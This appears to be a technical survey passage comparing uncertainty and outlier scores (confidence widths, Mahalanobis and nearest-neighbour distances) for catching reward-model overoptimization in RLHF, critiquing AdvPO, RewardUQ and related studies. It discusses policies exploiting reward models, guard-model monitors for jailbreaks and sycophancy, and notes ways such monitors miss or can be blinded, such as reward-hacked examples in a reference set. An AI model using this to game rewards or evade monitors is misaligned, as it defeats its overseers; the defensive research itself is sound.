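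In a small example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them doesn't test the first coordinate. With their normalization and λ = 0.01, the first response has a width of 10, and the width grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues propose subtracting a reference vector v from the embedding before computing the width. With v = (1, 0), the width falls to 1.0. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common embedding in the data for v. But a single vector can't cancel features that vary from prompt to prompt, so it seems better to subtract the embedding of a reference response to the same prompt, such as one written by the SFT model. The table shows the widths for the 100-pair example, assuming that the reference response contains no code.

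| Feature of the new response | Single embeddings in M | Difference vectors in M | Difference vectors in M, reference response subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains code | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language of the question | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Only the last column separates the feature that a policy could exploit from the one that it couldn't.

*RewardUQ* builds its matrix from difference vectors but doesn't subtract a reference. It gives each response its own confidence interval and counts a preference as confident if the intervals don't overlap. In Zhu and colleagues' example, both intervals would be very wide and overlap, even though the uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards is small. A developer who wants to know whether one response is better than another should compute the confidence width of that difference directly.

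The procedure needs little compute or memory. The developer embeds every training pair once, sums the products zz' (weighted, if possible), adds λ to the diagonal and inverts the result. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the matrix takes up about 67 MB at 32-bit precision.

### Does AdvPO's proof support its matrix?

Zhang and colleagues do offer a theorem for their version. It says that, with probability 1 − δ,

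|r* − r̂| ≤ b√(e'M_D⁻¹e) + constant,

if the network is infinitely wide and a certain matrix describing its training, the neural tangent kernel, is positive definite. The proof first bounds the error in the head's weights and then converts this into an error in the reward. The first step appears to be wrong.

It borrows an inequality from *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (Li, Lu and Zhou, 2017), which studies a different problem. In that problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, such as which news article to recommend, and observes a reward, such as a click. Summing over single vectors is correct there because each feature vector has its own observed outcome, whereas in preference data one label belongs to two embeddings.

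The borrowed inequality is

‖φ̂ − φ*‖²_M_D ≤ ‖G‖²_M_D⁻¹ / κ²,

where κ is now a lower bound on the slope of the link function, and G adds up the errors in the predicted probabilities, each multiplied by the corresponding embedding. In a pair, the two predicted probabilities sum to 1, so their errors are equal and opposite. G therefore simplifies to

G = Σ [σ(φ̂·zᵢ) − σ(φ*·zᵢ)] zᵢ,

which contains only difference vectors. Now suppose that φ̂ is correct except that the weight on the code feature is off by 1. None of the predicted probabilities change, so G is zero. The left side of the inequality is 101 and the right side is 0.

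Replacing the single embeddings with difference vectors fixes this step, since each difference vector has its own label. Even then, Li and colleagues' theorem requires a lot of data in every direction. Under their assumption that vectors have length at most 1, and with the usual constants for yes-or-no labels, the theorem needs at least 2,048d³ pairs, where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. For d = 4,096, that is about 140 trillion pairs. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues and of Das and colleagues avoid this requirement by including λ, so they are a better basis for the width.

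AdvPO's matrix probably comes from *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020), which Zhang and colleagues say they follow. The algorithm in that paper computes a width from a network's last hidden layer. It also receives a numerical reward for each embedding, so summing over single embeddings is correct there.

The infinite-width assumption lets the theorem account for errors in the encoder, which real reward models train along with the head. In an infinitely wide network, training barely moves each weight, so the effect of imperfect encoder weights is approximately linear and has an upper limit, which becomes the constant in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier work that successfully applied similar theory to fine-tuning language models. They don't estimate the constant, and they argue that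 it can be ignored when comparing responses because it is the same for all of them. But only the limit is the same. Encoder errors such as feature collapse can be near zero for one response and near the limit for another, and the width would not reflect the difference.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the encoder is fixed and that the true reward is linear in its output. This assumption is just as unrealistic, but it makes clear that the bound covers only errors in the head. The derivation also requires φ̂ to minimize the loss for the final encoder, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the version of the whole network with the lowest validation loss. A developer can meet this requirement by refitting the head on the frozen embeddings, which is an easy optimization problem with a single minimum.

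The theorem doesn't specify b either, and Zhang and colleagues tuned it by trying 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b², so b was between 1 and 3.9. They wanted a value that kept the average uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. In their experiments with human preferences, the only automatic reward was the reward model's own score, so the choice of b depended partly on the score whose reliability was in question.

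Values of b this small are unlikely to give an ellipsoid that contains the true head. Under the Laplace approximation, a typical plausible head lies about √d from φ̂, which is 64 for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Two standard deviations are enough for one response chosen in advance, but a policy in training searches many responses for any direction in which the head overestimates reward. The tuned b is better understood as a penalty strength, like the coefficient of a KL penalty, than as a confidence level.

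### AdvPO's experiments

Even with a flawed proof, the width can work as a measure of unfamiliarity, because AdvPO's matrix still records which embeddings were common in training.

Zhang and colleagues tested it in a proxy-and-gold experiment on the datasets Anthropic HH (170,000 dialogues with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The policy and the proxy reward model both started from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023. Gold models with 13 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the researchers then deliberately mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke as much overoptimization as possible.

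Every ten steps they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty of the policy's responses. For comparison they used two ensembles, one of three 7-billion-parameter reward models and one of three 3-billion-parameter models. The smaller ensemble was closer in total size to the single 7-billion-parameter proxy. The table shows the correlation between each uncertainty estimate and the gap between proxy and gold reward.

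| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence width | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Three 7B reward models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Three 3B reward models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The width matched or beat an ensemble that needed three times as many forward passes. The comparison with the smaller ensemble is less informative because its members came from a different base model and were probably worse reward models. Using five of them didn't help on TL;DR. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter policy and proxy, the width again rose with the gap.

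These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they appear to describe how average uncertainty and the average gap changed over a training run. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be highly correlated, so the number of training steps, the length of the responses or the KL divergence from the SFT model might have correlated with the gap nearly as well. The study didn't compare the width with any of these. The results suggest that a developer can use the width to notice when a run is going wrong, but they don't show that it can pick out the badly scored responses within a batch, which a penalty on individual responses requires.

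One comparison suggests that the confidence width reflects more than how long training has run. Zhang and colleagues also computed a Gaussian-process uncertainty from 2,000 training embeddings. On TL;DR, that uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, but the confidence width did not rise sharply over those steps.

A second experiment tested whether penalizing the width produces better policies. This time the reward models learned from human preferences. The researchers subtracted a multiple of each response's uncertainty from its reward during PPO and compared the resulting policy with one trained by ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its two verdicts disagreed or it declared a tie.

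The policy trained with the penalty won 50% of comparisons and lost 30% on TL;DR, and won 33.5% and lost 27.0% on Anthropic HH. The TL;DR difference, measured on 100 test prompts, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Anthropic HH difference, measured on 200, could easily be. Against a policy penalized with the 3-billion-parameter ensemble, it won by 64% to 26% on TL;DR and by 39.5% to 31.0% on Anthropic HH. The full AdvPO method trains the policy against the head in the ellipsoid that gives it the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses. It beat ordinary PPO by 75% to 18% on TL;DR and by 31.0% to 20.0% on Anthropic HH.

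### Evidence for the difference-vector version

Zhang and colleagues did not try a matrix of difference vectors, so their experiments can't show whether it would have done better. Das and colleagues used one to decide which pairs to send to annotators, repeatedly choosing the pairs whose difference vectors had the largest width. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the available pairs, chosen this way, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. They then used PPO to train policies, and the policy whose reward model was trained on 10% of the pairs, chosen by width, won about 60% of comparisons against the policy whose reward model was trained on the random 40%.

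They got a similar win rate with Gemma-2B on Anthropic HH, although they had filled the training pool with near-ties, which put random selection at a disadvantage. Later researchers have developed the idea further, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes several adaptations of D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses data to maximize the determinant of a matrix like M.

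These results show that the head learns a lot from comparisons in poorly covered directions, as the derivation predicts. They don't test whether a large width predicts a wrong score. *RewardUQ* comes closer to testing this. Its difference-vector width had the best combination of accuracy and justified confidence in most settings, though not on every training dataset. But it evaluated reward models on a fixed benchmark and did not use them to train policies, so it doesn't show how the difference-vector width behaves when a policy is optimizing against the score.

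## Computing Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances

The confidence width measures how well the training comparisons determine the reward head. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances do not use the reward head and measure only how unusual a response's embedding is compared with a reference set. Researchers developed both scores to detect inputs unlike a model's training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection, and most of the evidence about them comes from research on that task.

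### The Mahalanobis distance

The developer first embeds n reference responses, typically those in the preference data, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix

S = (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − μ)(eᵢ − μ)'.

A new response with embedding e then has the squared distance

D² = (e − μ)'S⁻¹(e − μ).

If we rotate the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated over the reference set, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is a sum with one term per coordinate. Each term is the squared offset from the reference mean divided by the reference variance along that coordinate. An offset of 3 adds 9 to D² if the standard deviation along that coordinate is 1, but 0.09 if the standard deviation is 10.

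The developer also needs a threshold above which a distance counts as large. If the embeddings follow a d-dimensional normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In two dimensions, 99% of points then have a D² below 9.21. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) applies this cutoff to a two-number description of each token.

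This threshold is fragile in high dimensions. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, D² averages 4,096 and the 99% cutoff is about 4,310, so D averages 64 and its cutoff is 65.6. Noise in the estimated covariance can inflate every distance by 3%, which would put most ordinary responses over the threshold. Real embeddings also aren't normally distributed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a standard normality test on an image classifier's embeddings, and every class failed.

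It's safer to set the threshold at the 99th percentile of D for reference-like responses that were not used to estimate μ and S. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold this way, using ordinary safe conversations. It describes typical distances as 50 to 100 across several models, but if the embeddings were normally distributed, nearly all of one model's distances would fall in a band about three units wide.

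### How it differs from the confidence width

Both scores have the form vᵀA⁻¹v for a vector v, but they use different matrices for A. S is an average over single embeddings, centred on their mean. M is a sum over difference vectors, without centring, and it grows as annotators label more pairs.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, one for how detailed a response is and one for whether it contains code. In each of 100 preference pairs, one response has a detail value of 1 and the other −1. Both responses contain code in half of the pairs, and neither does in the rest. The mean embedding is then (0, ½), and the variances are 1 and ¼. Every difference vector is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), so with λ = 1 the diagonal entries of M are 401 and 1. The table compares two new responses, with widths measured relative to a plain response at (0, 0).

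| New response | Embedding | Mahalanobis distance | Confidence width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detail, with code | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Extreme detail, no code | (3, 0) | 3.2 | 0.15 |

The detailed response is more doubtful by Mahalanobis distance, with a D² of 10 that exceeds the 99% cutoff, but the response with code is more doubtful by confidence width, because no comparison tested the weight on code. Ten times as many pairs of the same kind would reduce the detailed response's width to about a third and leave its Mahalanobis distance unchanged.

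Either ranking could be right. If the true reward is linear, the detailed response's score is reliable, because the data determine the weight on detail well. But if extra detail stops helping beyond the range annotators saw, as with the overlong answers that Gao and colleagues described, the score is too high and the width does not reveal the error. The Mahalanobis distance can detect such extrapolation errors, while the width can detect errors from weights that the data never determined.

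AdvPO's width, which sums over single embeddings, is closer to a Mahalanobis distance than to the difference-vector width. If one embedding coordinate has the same value for every response and λ is negligible, AdvPO's width equals √((1 + D²)/N), where N is the number of embeddings and D is the Mahalanobis distance computed from the other coordinates. The width then ranks responses exactly as D does. So to the extent that embeddings share a large common component, AdvPO's experiments are also evidence about the Mahalanobis distance.

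### Subtracting a background distance

Because D² adds up thousands of terms, ordinary variation in most of them can hide a real difference in a few directions. Suppose a response is six standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in 4,000 others. The unusual direction adds 36 to D², but the total from the other directions has a standard deviation of 89 across responses. D² would distinguish such responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of only about 0.61.

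*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a classifier of small photographs when the outliers were similar photographs from other categories. Only the 120 directions with the most variance separated the outliers from the in-distribution photographs. The remaining directions contributed about equally to both groups' distances, and the AUROC was 0.750.

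Their solution was the relative Mahalanobis distance, D² − D₀², where D₀ is the distance to a second, broader "background" distribution. The subtraction cancels the contribution of any direction in which the two distributions have the same mean and spread. In the example above, if the background is much wider in the unusual direction and the same in the other 4,000, almost all of the 36 remains and the noise is removed. On the photographs, the AUROC rose to 0.811. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found that the plain distance is poor at detecting outliers close to the training data.

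Ren, Fort and colleagues measured D from the nearest category mean and fitted the background to the whole training set regardless of category. Preference data have no categories, so this method would fit the same distribution twice and give a relative distance of zero. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) solved this problem for language models by fitting the background to a broad collection of web text. Similarly, a developer could fit one distribution to the reward model's embeddings of the preference data and the background to its embeddings of a wide mix of prompts and responses.

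The correction may matter less for reward models, because they are fine-tuned. With embeddings from BERT before fine-tuning, the relative distance raised the AUROC for detecting out-of-scope chatbot requests from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning on the request categories, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the features that don't help distinguish the categories. In a test on bacterial DNA, however, the relative distance still helped after fine-tuning, raising the AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720.

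Subtracting the background distance can also hide outliers. In any direction where the background data is no more spread out than the preference data, a response can be arbitrarily far out and still have a relative distance of zero or less. A policy that drifts into text unlike both collections could therefore look ordinary.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour distance needs no mean, covariance or assumption about the shape of the data. Sun and colleagues compute it as follows:

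1. Divide every reference embedding by its length, so that all have length 1, and store them.
2. Do the same to the new embedding.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to every stored embedding and take the k-th smallest.

On images, the share of outliers that the detector missed was 61 percentage points higher without normalization, because ordinary images had longer embeddings and were therefore further apart. With a linear reward head, however, tripling an embedding's length triples the reward but leaves the normalized distance unchanged, so the distance can't be used to detect a response that earns a high reward only because its embedding is long.

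With k = 1, a single stray or mislabelled reference response can make a strange response look familiar. A large k reduces this risk, but k must stay below the size of the smallest group that should count as familiar. If the preference data contain 30 poems and k is 50, every new poem will look like an outlier. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for a dataset of 50,000 images and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best k fell to 10, and the detector worked about as well as before.

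The threshold can come from the reference set. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measures the distance from each reference embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set and uses a high percentile of these distances as the threshold. In preference data, each response is paired with another response to the same prompt, which could make these distances too small, so responses to held-out prompts are a better choice for setting the threshold.

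An exact nearest-neighbour search takes more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, but little compared with running the reward model. With 200,000 stored embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, the search takes about 820 million multiplications per response and 3.3 GB of memory, against 17 million and 67 MB for the Mahalanobis distance. An 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about ten times as many multiplications as the search to process a single token. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet test, searching the full set raised the time per image from 7.0 to 10.3 milliseconds, and searching 1% of it added no measurable time. The Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds per image.

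### A midpoint between two clusters

Preference data include very different kinds of responses, such as code, poems and medical advice, which may form separate clusters in the embedding space. A single normal distribution fits such data poorly.

Suppose the reference set has ten embeddings in two clusters. The right-hand cluster consists of (5, 0) and the four points one unit above, below, left and right of it. The left-hand cluster is the same around (−5, 0). The mean is (0, 0), the variances are 25.4 and 0.4, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The table gives D² and the distance to the third-nearest neighbour for three new points. (It omits normalization, which in two dimensions would leave only an angle.)

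| New point | D² | Third-nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 0.5), inside the right-hand cluster | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| (5, 2), just above that cluster | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| (0, 0), midway between the clusters | 0 | 5.0 |

Under the single Gaussian, the midpoint is the most typical point possible, although no point in the reference set is within four units of it. The Gaussian flags the point just above the cluster as an outlier, even though that point is much closer to the data than the midpoint. The nearest-neighbour distance ranks all three points sensibly.

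A separate mean for each cluster would also solve this. The midpoint has a D² of 62.5 when measured from the nearer cluster's mean using the spread within clusters. But a developer would first have to find the clusters, for example by grouping the preference data by task.

The same problem may explain why the ensemble in *Pessimism's Paradox* disagreed more about responses closer to the centre of the training data. The study measured cosine distance to a single average embedding, and a response can be close to the average without being close to any of the data. The study also compared only three policies, so the pattern could be chance, since three random values fall in a given order one time in six.

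### Results on images

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) made the Mahalanobis distance popular for neural networks. Lee et al. trained a classifier on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested whether the distance to the nearest category mean could pick out pictures of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the classifier's own confidence. It rose to 0.991 when they slightly altered each image to reduce its distance and combined distances from several layers. Much of the method's reputation therefore comes from additions to the basic formula.

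Sun and colleagues compared the two distances on the same classifiers. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images and counted the outliers that were also accepted. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, the Mahalanobis distance missed 37.9% of outliers on average and the nearest-neighbour distance missed 29.2%. The Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five outlier sets, including the house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the Mahalanobis distance missed 87.4% and the nearest-neighbour distance missed 54.7%. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to more complex data, which a normal distribution for each category fits less well.

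Thresholding the nearest-neighbour distance is provably equivalent to thresholding an estimated probability that an input is ordinary, assuming that outliers are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of the data. Optimized responses don't satisfy this assumption, because the policy moves towards whichever regions the reward model overrates.

### Results on language models

The ranking reversed on text. Ren, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to summarize BBC articles, then gave it documents from elsewhere. It sometimes failed badly on these, for instance summarizing CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The researchers averaged the last layer's outputs over the tokens of each summary and measured how far this average was from the embeddings of the BBC training summaries. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of document from BBC articles.

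| Source of the documents | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.860 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publishers | 0.791 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.948 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.926 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.968 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

The nearest-neighbour distance may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers copied k = 1,000 from the ImageNet experiments without tuning it, although their training set was much smaller. They acknowledge that another value might have worked better. When they used embeddings of the articles instead of the summaries, the nearest-neighbour distance did best on CNN and Daily Mail, scoring 0.887 against 0.828 for the relative Mahalanobis distance and 0.651 for the plain one.

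These distances were much worse at predicting which summaries were bad. People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources. Across all 400, the rank correlation with poor quality was 0.385 for the relative distance, compared with 0.300 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the output is under the model. Among the BBC summaries alone, the correlation was 0.053 for the relative distance and 0.256 for perplexity. The distance mostly separated chat dialogues, whose summaries were worse, from BBC articles, and did little to rank the BBC summaries by quality. Combining the two scores raised the overall correlation to 0.415.

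A failure to detect outliers can be desirable. In a parallel experiment on translation, legal texts scored as more familiar than ordinary test sentences on the relative distance (AUROC 0.389), but the model also translated legal texts best.

The most relevant recent test, by Feng and colleagues, used guard models, which are language models with an added output layer that rates how unsafe a conversation is. Their architecture is close to a reward model's, but their training labels apply to single conversations, not pairs. Feng and colleagues trained the guard models on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour, then tested whether the models could recognize those kinds. They added a multiple of the conversation's Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations to each guard model's score.

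With thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the new misbehaviour on its own and 44.8% with the distance added. An ensemble of five guard models caught 37.1%. The distance helped most with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, raising detection from 46.3% to 64.7%. For insecure code, it raised detection only from zero to 1.8%.

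The distance also made the monitor flag 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set reduced this to 7.6% without reducing the detection of misbehaviour. Twenty examples barely move the mean, but they increase the variance in the direction in which Swahili text differs, which lowers D because D is measured in units of that spread. A few examples can therefore fix false alarms, but a few reward-hacked responses in the reference set could hide later hacks in the same way.

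Results on factual errors are less encouraging. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, including Mahalanobis distances, on three language models and four benchmarks. The link between these scores and unsupported statements varied widely and was often weak.

### Results on reward models

No published work appears to have tested the nearest-neighbour distance on a reward model trained on preferences. Mahalanobis distances have been tested more directly, mainly in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), but in an embedding space trained specially for the purpose.

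In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that judges English summaries and translated its inputs into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when they translated only the prompts, and to 65.7% when they translated only the responses. This suggests that a distance score should be sensitive to unusual responses as well as unusual prompts.

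LeVine and colleagues used an energy score instead of distances to the training data, because developers don't always release those data. The score is −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses, and it detected translated responses with an AUROC of 0.728. Adding a constant to both rewards changes the energy by the same amount, which is a weakness because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves that constant undetermined for each prompt. Embedding distances don't depend on the constant in this way.

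The nearest-neighbour distance has had some success as a training signal in robotics. *DistAL* (2026) penalizes a robot's policy at each step by the distance between its camera input and that input's nearest neighbours in the original training data. This distance predicted failure better than the other outlier scores the study compared. The penalty treats situations close to the training data as better, which is reasonable if those data show robots doing their tasks well. Preference data, however, contain a rejected response for every preferred one, so a response can be close to these data and still be bad.

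## Choosing the embedding and the reference set

To use the distance formulas, the developer must choose which vector represents a response and which other responses to compare it with. Both choices affect which responses look unusual.

### Final token or mean over tokens

A language model computes a vector at every token, but the reward head uses only the one at the final token. In a standard language model, each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the final token's vector can reflect the whole response.

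Feng and colleagues added Mahalanobis distances to their guard model and compared ways of combining the vectors. The table shows the percentage of new kinds of misbehaviour that the model caught with each method. Without a distance, it caught 38.8%.

| Vector | Generic encoder | Guard model's own encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Largest value in each coordinate | 40.0 | 40.6 |
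| Final token | 39.4 | 44.8 |

Only the final token of the trained encoder added more than two percentage points. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the training loss reaching the encoder through the final token, so the encoder learns to separate safe from unsafe conversations there. Reward models also learn through the final token, so the result probably carries over to them, although this comparison used only one 9-billion-parameter model.

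Averaging can also hide an anomaly completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token texts. Ordinary texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while outliers have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The mean is close to (0, 0) in both groups, so no distance between means can separate them. In long texts, averaging dilutes an anomaly. If five of 500 token vectors move by 10 units, the mean moves by at most 0.1.

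AP-OOD replaces the plain average of a text's token vectors with weighted averages. For each of several learned directions w, it gives a token with vector z a weight proportional to exp(βw·z), so that tokens pointing along w count most. It then compares the weighted average with the equivalent average over the training texts. When β is zero and there are as many directions as coordinates, this is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a summarizer trained on BBC articles, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary articles. The Mahalanobis distance between means missed 39.7% of outliers on average, and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. The gain was much smaller on translation, where the best earlier method missed 77.1% and AP-OOD missed 70.4%.

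A reward model's final-token embedding is a kind of weighted summary of the text, with weights learned by predicting preferences. If an odd passage doesn't change this embedding, it doesn't change the score either, and that may be the error. An outlier score computed from the same embedding would miss the passage too, so a developer worried about short, harmful passages that don't affect the reward model's score would also need a token-level detector.

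Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that the final token is usually an end-of-text marker. A response cut off at the length limit has no such marker, so its vector comes from an ordinary token and may look unusual for that reason alone.

### Last layer or a middle layer

The reward is linear only in the vector that the reward head multiplies (the last layer's output after any final normalization), so the confidence width has to use that vector. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances can use any layer. A middle layer might still represent features that the last layer has discarded, such as whether a citation is real.

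*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) measured where preferences emerge in two 32-layer reward models. For about 695 preference pairs, Nadaf multiplied each layer's final-token vector by the reward head's weights and recorded the first layer where the preferred response's lead reached half its final size. In a Skywork reward model, this happened on average 90 to 93% of the way through the network, depending on the category of prompt. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 objectives, it happened after 64 to 78%, with wide variation between pairs. A vector from two-thirds of the way through the Skywork model would therefore show little of the eventual preference. But the head learned its weights for the last layer, so this method can miss preferences that earlier layers represent in other directions.

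*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also favours late layers, but for the policy's vectors rather than the reward model's. The 2026 paper reports that responses with the same preference label have more similar vectors than responses with different labels, and that this difference grows in deeper layers.

Research on outlier detection gives no such clear answer about which layer to use. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, found that the best layer depends on the type of outlier. They used chest X-rays, with outliers that included scans showing pacemakers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) studies language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted during training. It locates the signal in the middle layers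 of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. *LPDS* (2026), a method for testing how robustly language models solve problems, uses a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, chosen from initial experiments.

Combining layers avoids the need to choose one. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the Mahalanobis distances from every block of an image transformer and reports that intermediate layers improve detection in deeper networks. But an average can hide an outlier that is visible at only one layer. If D² doubles at one of 13 layers, the average rises by about 8%.

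No published study appears to have compared distance scores from different layers of a preference-trained reward model. Zhang and colleagues used only the last layer for AdvPO and left the others to future work. The last layer is the sensible default. A developer who suspects feature collapse could add a middle-layer distance as a separate alarm with its own threshold, but it would probably raise more false alarms over differences unrelated to quality.

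### A reward-trained or a generic encoder

To check an existing reward model, a developer should normally use its own encoder, since that encoder determines the score. The choice is more open when training a new reward head on a frozen encoder. *RewardUQ*, by Yang, Stante and colleagues, is the main comparison of encoders for this purpose. It covers four ways of estimating a reward r and its uncertainty u:

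- **Head ensemble:** 20 small neural networks on one frozen encoder. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of their scores.
- **LoRA ensemble:** eight adapters, each of which also modifies the encoder.
- **Dropout:** a policy trained directly on preferences, whose implied reward for a response depends on how much more probable training has made it. The uncertainty comes from randomly switching off parts of the embedding 20 times.
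- **Bayesian linear head:** one linear head on a frozen encoder. The uncertainty is the confidence width computed from unweighted difference vectors.

The generic encoders were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The reward-trained encoders were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork trained further on preferences. Yang and colleagues trained each method on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested it on RewardBench. They ran the LoRA and dropout methods only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because those methods take a lot of compute.

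A prediction is confident if the two responses' intervals, r ± βu, don't overlap. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and the model is confident in CT of the right ones and CF of the wrong ones, the ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and is confident in 600 of its right answers and 50 of its wrong ones. Its score is 600/840 − 50/360 = 0.58. If it were confident in every answer, its score would be 0.40.

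The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings and did especially well on the Skywork encoders. On generic encoders, both methods that keep the encoder frozen did worse than the LoRA and dropout methods, which can adapt the encoder to preferences. The head ensemble beat the linear head on UltraFeedback, even though Yang and colleagues tuned every method's settings on that dataset. They decline to recommend one method overall, and in their summary they list the choice of starting model as the most important factor. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which they attribute to overconfidence.

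The ranking score depends heavily on accuracy. A model that is right on 90% of pairs and confident on all of them scores 0.62, more than the 80% model above, whose uncertainty estimates are useful. Some of the benefit of the Skywork encoders therefore comes from better predictions, though Yang and colleagues also report a better balance of confident right and wrong answers. The score also depends on β, which they set to 0.5 for the linear head and 2 for the head ensemble and dropout.

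A more serious problem for judging distance scores is that a prediction counts as confident when the gap between the two rewards exceeds β(u₁ + u₂). Even if u were the same for every response, predictions with large gaps would count as confident, and the model could still score well. So the linear head's results don't show that its widths identify unreliable scores better than the size of the gap does.

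Yang and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates without the complications of policy training. But training a policy with an uncertainty penalty selects for responses with high rewards and low measured uncertainty, and a fixed benchmark contains few responses selected this way.

Training on the task also has a drawback. Feng and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a 32-billion-parameter guard model and found that ordinary conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic conversations, which were absent from the training data, lay along the same line, and adding the distance improved their detection relatively little. They suspect that the model had collapsed distinctions that weren't needed in training. A generic encoder may preserve more of them, but its distances were hardly any use in the pooling comparison above.

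### Keeping the prompt from dominating

Much of the variation between embeddings comes from what the prompt asks for. The embeddings of a poem and a tax calculation are far apart even if both are ordinary answers, and this variation can hide a response that is unusual only for its prompt.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) show the size of this effect in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They collected answers from eight language models to the same 799 prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model had written each answer from its embedding. The classifier was right 66.0% of the time, and 83.8% when they first subtracted the average embedding of the eight answers to each prompt. Their general-purpose encoder received only the answers, so the topic of an answer was enough to obscure its style. A reward model also takes the prompt as input, which could make the problem worse,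 though training with the Bradley-Terry loss does little to make it emphasize differences between prompts.

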